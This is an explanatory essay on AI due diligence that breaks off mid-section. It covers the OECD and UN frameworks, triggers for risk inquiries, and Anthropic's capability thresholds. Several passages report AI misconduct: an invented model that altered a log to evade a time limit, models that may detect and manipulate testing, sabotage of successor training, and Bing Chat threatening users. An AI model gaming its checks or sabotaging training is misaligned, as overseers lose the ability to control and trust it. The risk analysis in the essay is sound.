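# Organisational due diligence on the benefits and harms of advanced AI

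## What due diligence means for an organisation working on advanced AI

Due diligence is an organisation's continuing inquiry into the harm it may cause or be linked to, and the steps it takes in response. In its older business sense, the phrase means the checks a buyer makes before a purchase. The wider sense grew out of United Nations work on companies and human rights, and governments have since extended it to companies that build, supply or use artificial intelligence.

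Due diligence is harder to apply to advanced AI than to most products. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, sells one general-purpose system to customers who put it to thousands of uses. The same model may help a laboratory look for a drug and help a criminal break into a hospital's network. Some experts expect the technology to bring enormous gains in health and wealth, while others see a serious chance that it kills everyone. Despite this disagreement, organisations have to decide by particular dates whether to train, release, fund or buy a model.

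### From a buyer's check to an inquiry into harm

Bonnitcha and McCorquodale's *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles* traces two separate origins of the term. Roman law held people liable for accidentally harming others if they had fallen short of the conduct expected of a prudent head of a household, and that standard influenced the modern law of negligence. In commerce, a firm that wants to buy another protects itself by examining the target's contracts, accounts and legal troubles to find out what it is buying and what it should pay. Such a check covers polluted land because the buyer may become liable for it, not because of the harm to people who live there.

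Selvaratnam, in *The Rise of Human Rights Due Diligence (Part I)*, begins the history of commercial due diligence with the US Securities Act of 1933. The Act made certain people liable for false statements in the documents that register a security, unless they had first made a "reasonable investigation". Checks before mergers came later and were still fairly limited in the 1980s. Draft UN norms of 2003 were a first attempt to apply the idea to human rights, but they were not approved.

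John Ruggie, a Harvard professor who served as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, took up due diligence again in 2008. According to *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles* (Ruggie and Sherman, 2017), he wanted a search for risks "over the entire life cycle of a project or business activity". The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the resulting *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (United Nations, 2011) on 16 June 2011. Under the principles, a company has to consider risks to the people whose rights are at stake as well as risks to itself. It should start assessing these risks as early as possible in a new activity and reassess them before major decisions such as a product launch.

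Under the commentary to the principles, good works do not offset a failure to respect rights, so an AI developer cannot make up for an abuse by running a charitable programme. Nor should it assume that carrying out due diligence clears it of liability.

Scholars disagree about how far due diligence excuses a company. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale argue that the principles confuse the two older meanings of the term, which makes it unclear when a company must remedy harm. They would hold a company responsible for its own infringements however careful it had been, but for those of third parties only if it had been careless. Ruggie and Sherman reject this reading. They argue that responsibility follows from a company's involvement, whether it causes the harm, contributes to it, or is directly linked to it through its products or business partners. The difference is large for a model developer, because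 its worst harms may well come about through customers' use of the model. Under the first view, a careful developer has nothing to remedy when a customer does damage, whereas under the second it must respond if its product played a part, though what it must do depends on how it was involved.

### The OECD's six steps

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, turned the UN's approach into practical instructions for companies. The OECD (2018) adopted general guidance on 31 May of that year. In February 2026 it followed with the OECD *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which it released at the India AI Impact Summit. All its member countries back the AI guidance, as do 17 partner governments and the European Union, according to the OECD. Compliance is voluntary, although lawmakers increasingly write expectations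 of this kind into statute. The six steps are these:

1. Write responsible conduct into the organisation's policies and management, and make senior people answerable for it.
2. Identify the actual and potential harms connected with the organisation's operations, products and services, and assess the most significant ones in depth.
3. Stop activities that cause harm, and prevent or reduce harm that may still come.
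4. Track whether the measures are carried through and whether they work.
5. Communicate how the organisation is dealing with the harms.
6. Where harm has occurred, provide remediation or cooperate in it, when that is appropriate.

The OECD wants companies to work on all six due diligence steps at once and keep returning to them. For instance, if a complaint surfaces during tracking, the company reopens the assessment.

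The OECD's guidance addresses three groups: suppliers of inputs such as data, computing power and capital; enterprises that design, develop, deploy and operate AI systems; and businesses in any sector that use the systems. One company can belong to several groups. The OECD expects all three groups to carry out due diligence, though most of its worked examples concern developers and operators.

Due diligence under the OECD's framework can already lead a company not to build a system. Where severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the OECD tells companies to stop development and deployment until they can manage the risk. A developer that doubts it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one. The OECD says much less about benefits. It mentions them mainly as general encouragement, and suggests that companies consider them when choosing between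 safety measures. That makes sense for a framework meant to avoid harm, but a company deciding whether to release a model at all needs some way to weigh benefits against harms.

### Severity, likelihood and expected value

The UN and the OECD judge the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (how hard it is to restore the victims to where they were). Likelihood is the estimated probability that the harm occurs in a stated period.

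Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, good or bad, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an AI system for dispatching ambulances might save 100 lives in a year if it worked and lead to 500 deaths if it failed.

- At a 10% chance of failure: (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 500) = +40 lives.
- At a 20% chance of failure: (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 500) = −20 lives.

The severity of failure is the same in both lines, but changing only its likelihood changes the sign of the answer. The break-even point is a one-in-six chance of failure. Two assessors who agree entirely about what failure would look like can therefore reach opposite recommendations if they disagree about how likely it is.

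The expected-value sum has well-known limitations. It treats a one-in-ten chance of 500 deaths as equal to 50 certain deaths, and it ignores irreversibility unless someone assigns that a value. The OECD expects a company facing both a rare, very severe harm and a common, milder one to show that it is watching both. It does not reduce everything to one number.

Likelihood is also easy to misjudge for AI models, because it has two parts. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, combine how often a model produces a harmful output with how often people use it for that task. A model that gives one harmful answer in 100,000 will give 500 a day if it produces 50 million answers a day. They leave irremediability out of their metrics because it depends on the organisation around the model. For example, a newspaper with editors can catch an error that an automatic feed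 would publish.

### Optimism and doom as decision rules

A decision rule specifies which action to take for each set of findings, such as "Release the system if its expected value is positive." Uncritical optimism and doom narratives also work as decision rules, but they lead to the same action whatever the findings are, so an assessment cannot affect the decision. Uncritical optimists build the system and attribute any reported danger to the fear that every new technology provokes. People who accept a doom narrative refuse to build it and treat a reassuring test result as a sign that the danger is hidden.

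In the interview Malice and Andreessen (2026), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that common fears about technology rest on a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity, and that AI will expand human capability instead of replacing it. At its best, this is an argument from experience. People have predicted ruin from one technology after another, and though the disruption was real, the gains were greater. Anyone who treats AI as an exception needs to give a reason. Delay also harms people who can't be identified, such as patients who die in the years before a treatment arrives.

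In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the optimists Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also fairly object that the critics who accuse them of helping to destroy the world offer no standard argument to answer. An assessor cannot evaluate a claimed danger if no observation could count against it.

On the other side, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to go on. Societies learned to live with earlier technologies partly by having accidents and correcting for them, which would be impossible after extinction. The argument doesn't require certainty. If a failure in the ambulance example killed eight billion people instead of 500, the system would be a bad bet at any chance of failure above about one in 80 million.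 Some pessimists put the chance much higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book, summarised in the encyclopedia article *Nate Soares*, that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would very likely end in human extinction.

But an optimist can use the same arithmetic and assign a very large value to the benefits too, so the result again depends on the estimates.

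Some people go beyond these views and treat the answer as fixed. In a 2023 manifesto, Andreessen counted trust and safety measures and tech ethics among the enemies of techno-optimism (Fortune, 2023). A company that believed this could hardly commission a safety assessment in good faith. Pessimists make the corresponding mistake when they apply a conclusion about superintelligence to every AI system, including one that reads X-rays. Mowshowitz's own rule is more careful than either because it sets a burden of proof, which evidence can meet.

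In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes two schools, one expecting change on the scale of the industrial revolution and the other expecting AI powerful enough to destroy the world, perhaps within three years. He thinks that more than medium confidence about where things are going is "totally crazy". Buterin is not neutral, since he dislikes plans to accelerate in the name of safety, but he seems right about confidence. Settled expectations have held up poorly in a field that went from chatbots to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in two years.

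An inquiry is sound only if it can end in a decision either to build or not to build. A simple way to check is for the people in charge to write down, before testing starts, which results would stop the project and which would let it go ahead. If they cannot name any results of one kind, they have already decided. Informed optimists can accept this procedure because they expect the evidence to favour them and would lose mostly time. Informed pessimists can accept it because it can end in a refusal, though they naturally worry that a company with a product to sell will never let that happen.

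### How far the risk depends on the builder

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that people can change how likely AI is to cause disaster. He objects that people sometimes imagine building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice". Whether criminals can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether the developer loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see what is going on inside, and whether it is willing, or required, to hold the model back when something looks wrong. Amodei concludes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

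Applied to the ambulance example, Amodei's argument is that the builder partly controls the chance of failure. A safeguard that cuts it from 20% to 10% turns an expected loss of 20 lives into an expected gain of 40. If he is right, due diligence has to ask how to build as well as whether to build, and an assessment that treats the model's safeguards as fixed is incomplete. Amodei has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since Anthropic's existence depends on it, which is a reason to ask for evidence on each risk but not to dismiss the argument.

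Mowshowitz (2026), a pessimist, concedes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that careless developers can make matters worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he complains that Amodei merely asserts that good operations and moderate caution will also be enough for far more capable systems. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI share human aims. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement as well, because the United States' lead over China is nowhere near that long.

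A developer may therefore be unable to control some risks, either because nobody yet has a technical solution or because the outcome depends on what rivals and governments do. Amodei partly acknowledges the second reason when he refers in his essay to the choices of "the societies that govern it" alongside those of the builders. The remaining disagreement is about how hard the technical problem is and how much time there is to solve it, and no single company's assessment will settle that.

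Both men accept that the opposite answer could be right in some circumstances. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants developers to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate, but if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American developers to resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

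For an organisation working on advanced AI, due diligence includes asking how much its own measures change the likelihood of each risk, and what evidence supports that estimate. People can already test a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons by trying to get past it, but nobody can run an equivalent test on a system much more capable than any that exists. The organisation may therefore have to record the effect of its safeguards on the risk from such a system as "unknown", because a reduction measured for the weapons risk does not apply to it.

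## Which risks should trigger a full inquiry

An organisation with dozens of AI projects cannot study every one in depth. It needs triggers, meaning facts about a system, its use or its record that oblige it to start a full inquiry. Choosing triggers requires some idea of which harms to look for, and people who work on AI disagree sharply about that.

### Which harms should count

Some people would start with the worst outcomes, however unlikely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, covers only catastrophic risks such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and separate policies cover other harms. Catastrophes might come first partly because they can't be repaired. A company that wrongly rejects a job applicant can apologise, pay compensation and correct the software, but nobody can undo the deaths from an engineered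 pandemic. Unlikely catastrophes can also have a high expected toll. A one-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths comes to 1,000 expected deaths, which is more than most faulty products cause. But that probability is usually somebody's judgement, and if the true figure is one in a million, the expected toll is a single death. Ranking risks this way can therefore put an imagined disaster ahead of ordinary harms, as long as the disaster is large enough.

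Others would begin with established harms and people's existing rights. Fraud with faked voices, leaks of private data and biased decisions hurt identifiable people now, and investigators know how to look for them. Both sides could cite the UN Guiding Principles, which say that a company unable to address everything at once should begin with the most severe harms and those that could not be remedied if it delayed. A harm can be severe without killing many people. The OECD's examples of grave harm include an AI system that helps set prison sentences, which may wrong one person at a time. But past harms are a poor guide to the risks of a system with new abilities.

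A third group wants to act only on demonstrated harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who lean this way. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California safety bill in 2024 because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote about the risk from artificial general intelligence, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." The investor Martin Casado wanted regulators to first know how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. These worries are reasonable, because a rule based on a wrong guess delays useful products and the people who guessed seldom bear the consequences.

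Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the fault without publishing a report on its causes. Researchers find it easier to measure openly insulting statements about a group than the subtler associations that remain after training. A clean record is also weak evidence that rare failures won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that killed its crew in 1986. Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should first aim to uncover evidence, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would help.

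They also compare calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. The comparison seems unfair to some of their opponents, since tobacco companies disputed evidence that existed, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. Still, their main point holds, and it applies even more to companies than to governments, because a developer has the models, logs and staff to investigate more cheaply than anyone else.

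Some of the disagreement disappears when people distinguish investigating a risk from acting on it. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, ask for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal". An inquiry commits an organisation to very little, so evidence too weak to justify cancelling a product can still justify a month's work to get better evidence. Someone who demands proof before action has no good reason to oppose that work.

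### Who writes the list

The OECD expects each enterprise to identify its own priority risks based on its circumstances, and declined to name priority risks for everyone. It expects enterprises to use sources such as complaints, court cases, incident databases and trade unions, and to show that their way of choosing is credible.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that campaigned for two years for stronger guidance, objects that the text "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". It wanted worked examples of harm to workers, the environment and competition, and a warning about selling to repressive governments. It still thinks the guidance is useful, particularly because it emphasises consulting the people affected.

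The criticism is a little overstated, because the OECD does reproduce a list of uses that other frameworks treat as high-risk, from weapons development to CV sorting and companion chatbots for children, and gives short examples of severe harm. But a company that writes its own list of priorities can leave off the harm it would find most awkward to discover, while a fixed list goes out of date. One workable compromise is to start from a list that outsiders compiled and record a reason for every item removed, so that readers can see the omissions and challenge them.

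### What 272 experts ranked highest

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) already ranks 24 kinds of risk, based on the judgments of 272 experts from 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

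The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would take no new measures, and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

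| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within the top five means almost nothing, because only 0.05 points separate the highest from the lowest. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody took new measures. Even with pragmatic measures, the chance stayed above 10% for environmental harm, for inequality and unemployment, and for three of the risks in the table.

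The experts tended to agree that a risk would do substantial damage but disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims that its makers did not intend). When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to pick three top concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity. The experts mostly agreed that developers of general-purpose AI and governments bear the most responsibility, but they disagreed about cloud and data providers. More data may not settle that disagreement, because it depends on how far back along a supply chain one thinks blame should extend.

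The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and such specialists often give higher odds to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Estimates for 2030 in earlier forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though for much larger catastrophes. The definition of catastrophe also treats $100 billion in losses as equivalent to a million deaths. That implies $100,000 per death, while US government agencies typically value a life at more than $10 million. An expert thinking of financial losses could therefore count a much less severe event as catastrophic than one thinking of deaths, so the 21.5% is not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths.

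A ranking like this helps catch omissions. If a frontier developer's list of risks omits power centralisation, the developer should explain why. The ranking cannot show how much one company's system adds to a risk, and nobody can test a model for some of the items, such as competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which risks are cheapest to reduce, so an organisation with a small budget needs more than their ranking to decide where to spend it.

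### How often a trigger should be wrong

Suppose a full inquiry costs $200,000 and would prevent a $100 million harm half the time. The inquiry pays for itself if the chance of harm is above 0.4%, because 0.004 × 0.5 × $100 million = $200,000. At that threshold, 249 of every 250 inquiries concern a harm that would not have happened anyway.

A well-set trigger for severe harm will therefore give mostly false alarms, and staff who have closed 50 empty inquiries may read the next one less carefully. The usual remedy is to work in stages: a short questionnaire for every project, a few days' work on those it flags, and a full inquiry into what still looks serious. The OECD suggests a questionnaire of this kind for companies that cannot assess every system in depth.

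Misses are harder to count than false alarms because nobody investigates a project that no trigger flagged. An organisation can estimate them by picking a few unflagged projects at random each year and examining them fully. Without these checks, managers see only the false alarms and will want to make the triggers less sensitive.

### Five kinds of trigger

**Type of use.** The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists areas in which AI systems count as high-risk, including recruitment, credit, education, policing and border control. A trigger based on use is easy to apply, because a company usually knows what it is selling. It works badly for a general-purpose model, which has no single use, and it misses customers who later change how they use a system. In one of the OECD's scenarios, an academic institution gets access to workplace surveillance software for a study of productivity, then uses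 it to monitor its own employees without their consent. False alarms are common where the category is broad, since software that tidies the layout of a CV falls under "employment" along with software that rejects applicants. The AI Act reduces false alarms by exempting many systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but the provider makes the first decision on whether its own system is exempt.

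**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can calculate training compute before training begins, and the result does not depend on the quality of a test.

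The amount of compute used to train a model is only loosely related to the danger it poses. A compute threshold misses small models trained on hazardous material and models that become more capable through better tools or longer reasoning. A 2023 US executive order partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A fixed threshold also produces more false alarms every year, because computing power gets cheaper and more ordinary models cross it.

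A compute threshold also doesn't specify which risks the inquiry should look for. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as, among other conditions, a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The number of people in the Delphi study's definition is 20,000 times higher. Anthropic uses the plain meaning of the term in its own policy and addresses the Californian definition in separate documents. A developer that uses only one definition could easily conduct a thorough inquiry into risks of the wrong scale.

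**Tested capability.** Testing what a model can do measures danger more directly, but the results can be hard to interpret. In an Anthropic exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but complains that nobody knows what score would have changed it.

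Capability tests miss abilities that the testers fail to draw out, and Anthropic acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Tests also become less useful as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its models could not yet automate entry-level research. The models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. False alarms occur because a test is usually easier than the real task, as when a model answers questions about a laboratory procedure but could not make a weapon.

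**Internal deployment.** A company may use a model for months before releasing it, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. The UK AI Security Institute said in October 2026 that risks now arise during development. Staff could misuse an internal model, thieves could steal it, or the model could sabotage the training of its successors. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They must also cover any other internal model that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

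A trigger based on internal deployment does not cover a hospital or bank that only buys AI, and it can miss problems that arise during training, before the model is deployed. At a frontier developer, a rule covering every internal use would constantly raise false alarms. For models that do not carry out large-scale autonomous research, Anthropic avoids most of these by requiring that the risk "significantly exceed" that of earlier models, but the company has to judge whether it does and can judge this wrongly.

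**Incidents.** A harm or near miss is good evidence that something can go wrong, so false alarms are fairly rare, apart from malicious or mistaken reports. But this evidence comes late, and too late if the harm is an irreversible catastrophe, so near misses are the most useful incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. An incident trigger also misses anything that goes unreported, and companies have reasons to keep embarrassing incidents quiet.

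Since the five triggers have different weaknesses, it makes sense to let any one of them start an inquiry. If each missed 40% of dangerous projects and the misses were independent, all five together would miss about 1% (0.4⁵). The real figure would be higher because the misses are related. For example, a small company that works in secret may escape several triggers for the same reason.

### Anthropic's four capability thresholds

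A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model which, once reached, calls for stronger safeguards or fuller analysis. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, has four:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
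- **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** The model can replace scarce expertise. With its help, a well-funded team could develop and deploy a new weapon, with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, where it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has enough autonomy and capacity for deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
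- **Automated research and development.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research.

In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its latest model had crossed the threshold for known weapons but, "with some uncertainty", not the one for novel weapons.

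The doubling in the automated-research threshold refers to the rate of progress, which Anthropic measures by multiplying gains. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. This differs from doubling each researcher's productivity, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double the results.

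Anthropic compares the current rate with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such contributions. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

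The July revision excluded one case. Suppose AI tools tripled the speed of research while a shortage of chips cut it to a third. Overall progress would not change, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the shortage might continue to cancel the gain. This is consistent with Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of runaway self-improvement. But a company could be close to crossing the threshold without having noticed, since a new supply of chips could end the shortage. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

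### What the other developers cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the version of September 2025, have different gaps:

| Risk | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Under study | Threshold |
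| Cyberattacks | None | Threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Misalignment and sabotage | Threshold | Under study | Exploratory levels |
| Large-scale manipulation | None | None | Threshold |

Anthropic tests its models for hacking ability and restricts what the public versions will do. But this policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, so no particular test result obliges the company to do more under it.

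Thresholds with similar names can differ widely. For AI self-improvement, a company would reach Anthropic's threshold if its rate of progress doubled. OpenAI's highest level includes progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months, although a lower level applies once a model works like a capable engineering assistant for every researcher.

None of the three companies has a threshold for power centralisation, unemployment or environmental damage, though the Delphi panel estimated that each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even with pragmatic measures. It is hard to imagine a laboratory test for any of these risks, and a company that relied only on capability thresholds would never start an inquiry into them.

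### When declaring a threshold is expensive

The more serious the consequences of crossing a threshold, the more reason a company has to find that it has not crossed it. Under Anthropic's original policy, if a model reached a certain threshold, the company would pause training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped this "binary trigger", partly because executives saw no sense in stopping alone while competitors went ahead. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, narrowly sides with Anthropic, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

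The present policy still attaches obligations to the automated-research threshold. Once Anthropic declares that a model has crossed it, the company must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers the model. If there is also clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

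In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR, which saw the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

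In Anthropic's example of a normal year, 1.97 corresponds to a 76-fold gain and the threshold to an 81-fold gain. No existing measure of AI progress is nearly precise enough to distinguish the two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3, with more than half of the acceleration probably due to AI. By the same arithmetic, the yearly gain could be anywhere from 17-fold to 729-fold.

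METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A few days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, again without declaring the threshold crossed, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. He had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. He also expected developers to act on an obvious danger even if no model had technically crossed a threshold.

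In Anthropic's favour, it gave METR extensive access to non-public data before the policy obliged it to, and METR agreed with its view of the actual danger. The July revision does not seem to have decided the outcome either, since METR found that overall progress had sped up, and the revision did not exclude that case. However, readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

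The incentive would be weaker if crossing a threshold led first to an inquiry, and to burdensome measures only if the findings called for them. The organisation could also start the inquiry as soon as the plausible range includes the threshold, even if the central estimate is still below it. If the range were 1.3 to 3 and the threshold 2, nobody would need to argue about whether the central estimate was 1.97 or 2. Anthropic already does something similar for misalignment, where it is enough that sabotage is plausible. For automated research, Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with lighter demands may be sensible. In May 2025, it also turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model required them.

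It also helps if the person who declares that a threshold has been crossed is not responsible for meeting the release date. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on a risk report and any release that follows from it. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers already create.

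### Three invented projects

A staffing agency rents a frontier model to put applicants' CVs into a standard layout. A start-up with 12 employees uses 3 × 10²³ operations to train a model that designs virus shells for carrying gene therapies into cells. A frontier developer has used 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train an unreleased model that runs experiments overnight to improve its successor.

| Trigger | CV formatter | Virus-shell designer | Overnight researcher |
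|---|---|---|---|
| Type of use | Yes: employment | Probably not: labelled as medicine | No: it has no customers |
| Training compute | No: the agency trained nothing | No: about a thirtieth of the EU's line | Yes: above both legal lines |
| Tested capability | No | Yes, if anyone runs the test | Unclear: progress at 1.8 times the old rate, range 1.2 to 2.9 |
| Internal deployment | No | No: staff check every design | Yes: autonomous research |
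| Incidents | None | None | Yes: it altered a log to get round a time limit |

The CV formatter looks like a false alarm, and a couple of days should be enough to find out. The agency compares 200 original CVs with the reformatted versions to check whether the software has dropped anything important, such as applicants' explanations of career breaks. If it has, the concern is justified. If not, the agency closes the inquiry and notes that it should be reopened if anyone proposes using the software to rank candidates.

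Four of the five triggers miss the virus-shell designer, which is the most worrying of the three to overlook. A model that helps a harmless virus to reach human cells and avoid the immune system might help a dangerous one to do the same. Neither legal compute threshold covers the start-up, which may never have heard of the tests that large developers run. The simplest fix is to ask, on the form that every project has to fill in, whether the output could help someone to make a pathogen more infectious or harder to treat. The question takes a minute to answer, and a "yes" should lead straight to a full inquiry, with an outside biologist involved before the start-up shares the model.

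Three triggers apply to the overnight researcher, and any one of them would be enough for a full inquiry. The developer does not have to decide whether 1.8 is close enough to the threshold of 2, because the range includes 2 and the altered log would justify an inquiry by itself. If the company had relied only on a central estimate of speed, the model would have continued training its successor while managers discussed that estimate.

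## Estimating the harms

Once an inquiry has started, somebody has to turn a worry such as "criminals might use this model to attack hospitals" into an estimate of the expected harm. They usually describe one path from the model to the harm and break it into stages. They then work out how often the harm already happens, estimate what the model adds, subtract what safeguards prevent, and give the answer as a range.

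In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer has trained a general-purpose model that writes and repairs software well, and wants to sell it. Its staff worry most about criminal gangs that break into large companies' networks, shut down the computers and demand a ransom. Without the model, gangs make 200 serious attempts a year, 0.5% of them succeed, and each success costs $500 million. The expected harm is therefore one successful attack a year, at a cost of $500 million.

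### Describing the path

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed version of this procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They criticise developers' safety frameworks for setting thresholds only for a model's capabilities, which are the source of the risk, and not for the risk itself. Aviation regulators do set limits on risk. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

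Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying three quantities: how often someone starts a chain of events, how likely the chain is to be completed, and how much harm follows if it is. For deliberate misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI could draw in new criminals and let existing ones work faster.

There are too many possible chains to model them all. When Murray and colleagues combined standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, they got 560 combinations. They kept those that have been common in the past, dropped implausible ones (amateur hackers rarely attack well-guarded military targets) and added a few new ones for variety.

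The invented developer divides its chosen path into four stages, each of which assumes success in the one before:

- The gang gets into the company's network: 10%.
- It reaches the systems that the business depends on: 20%.
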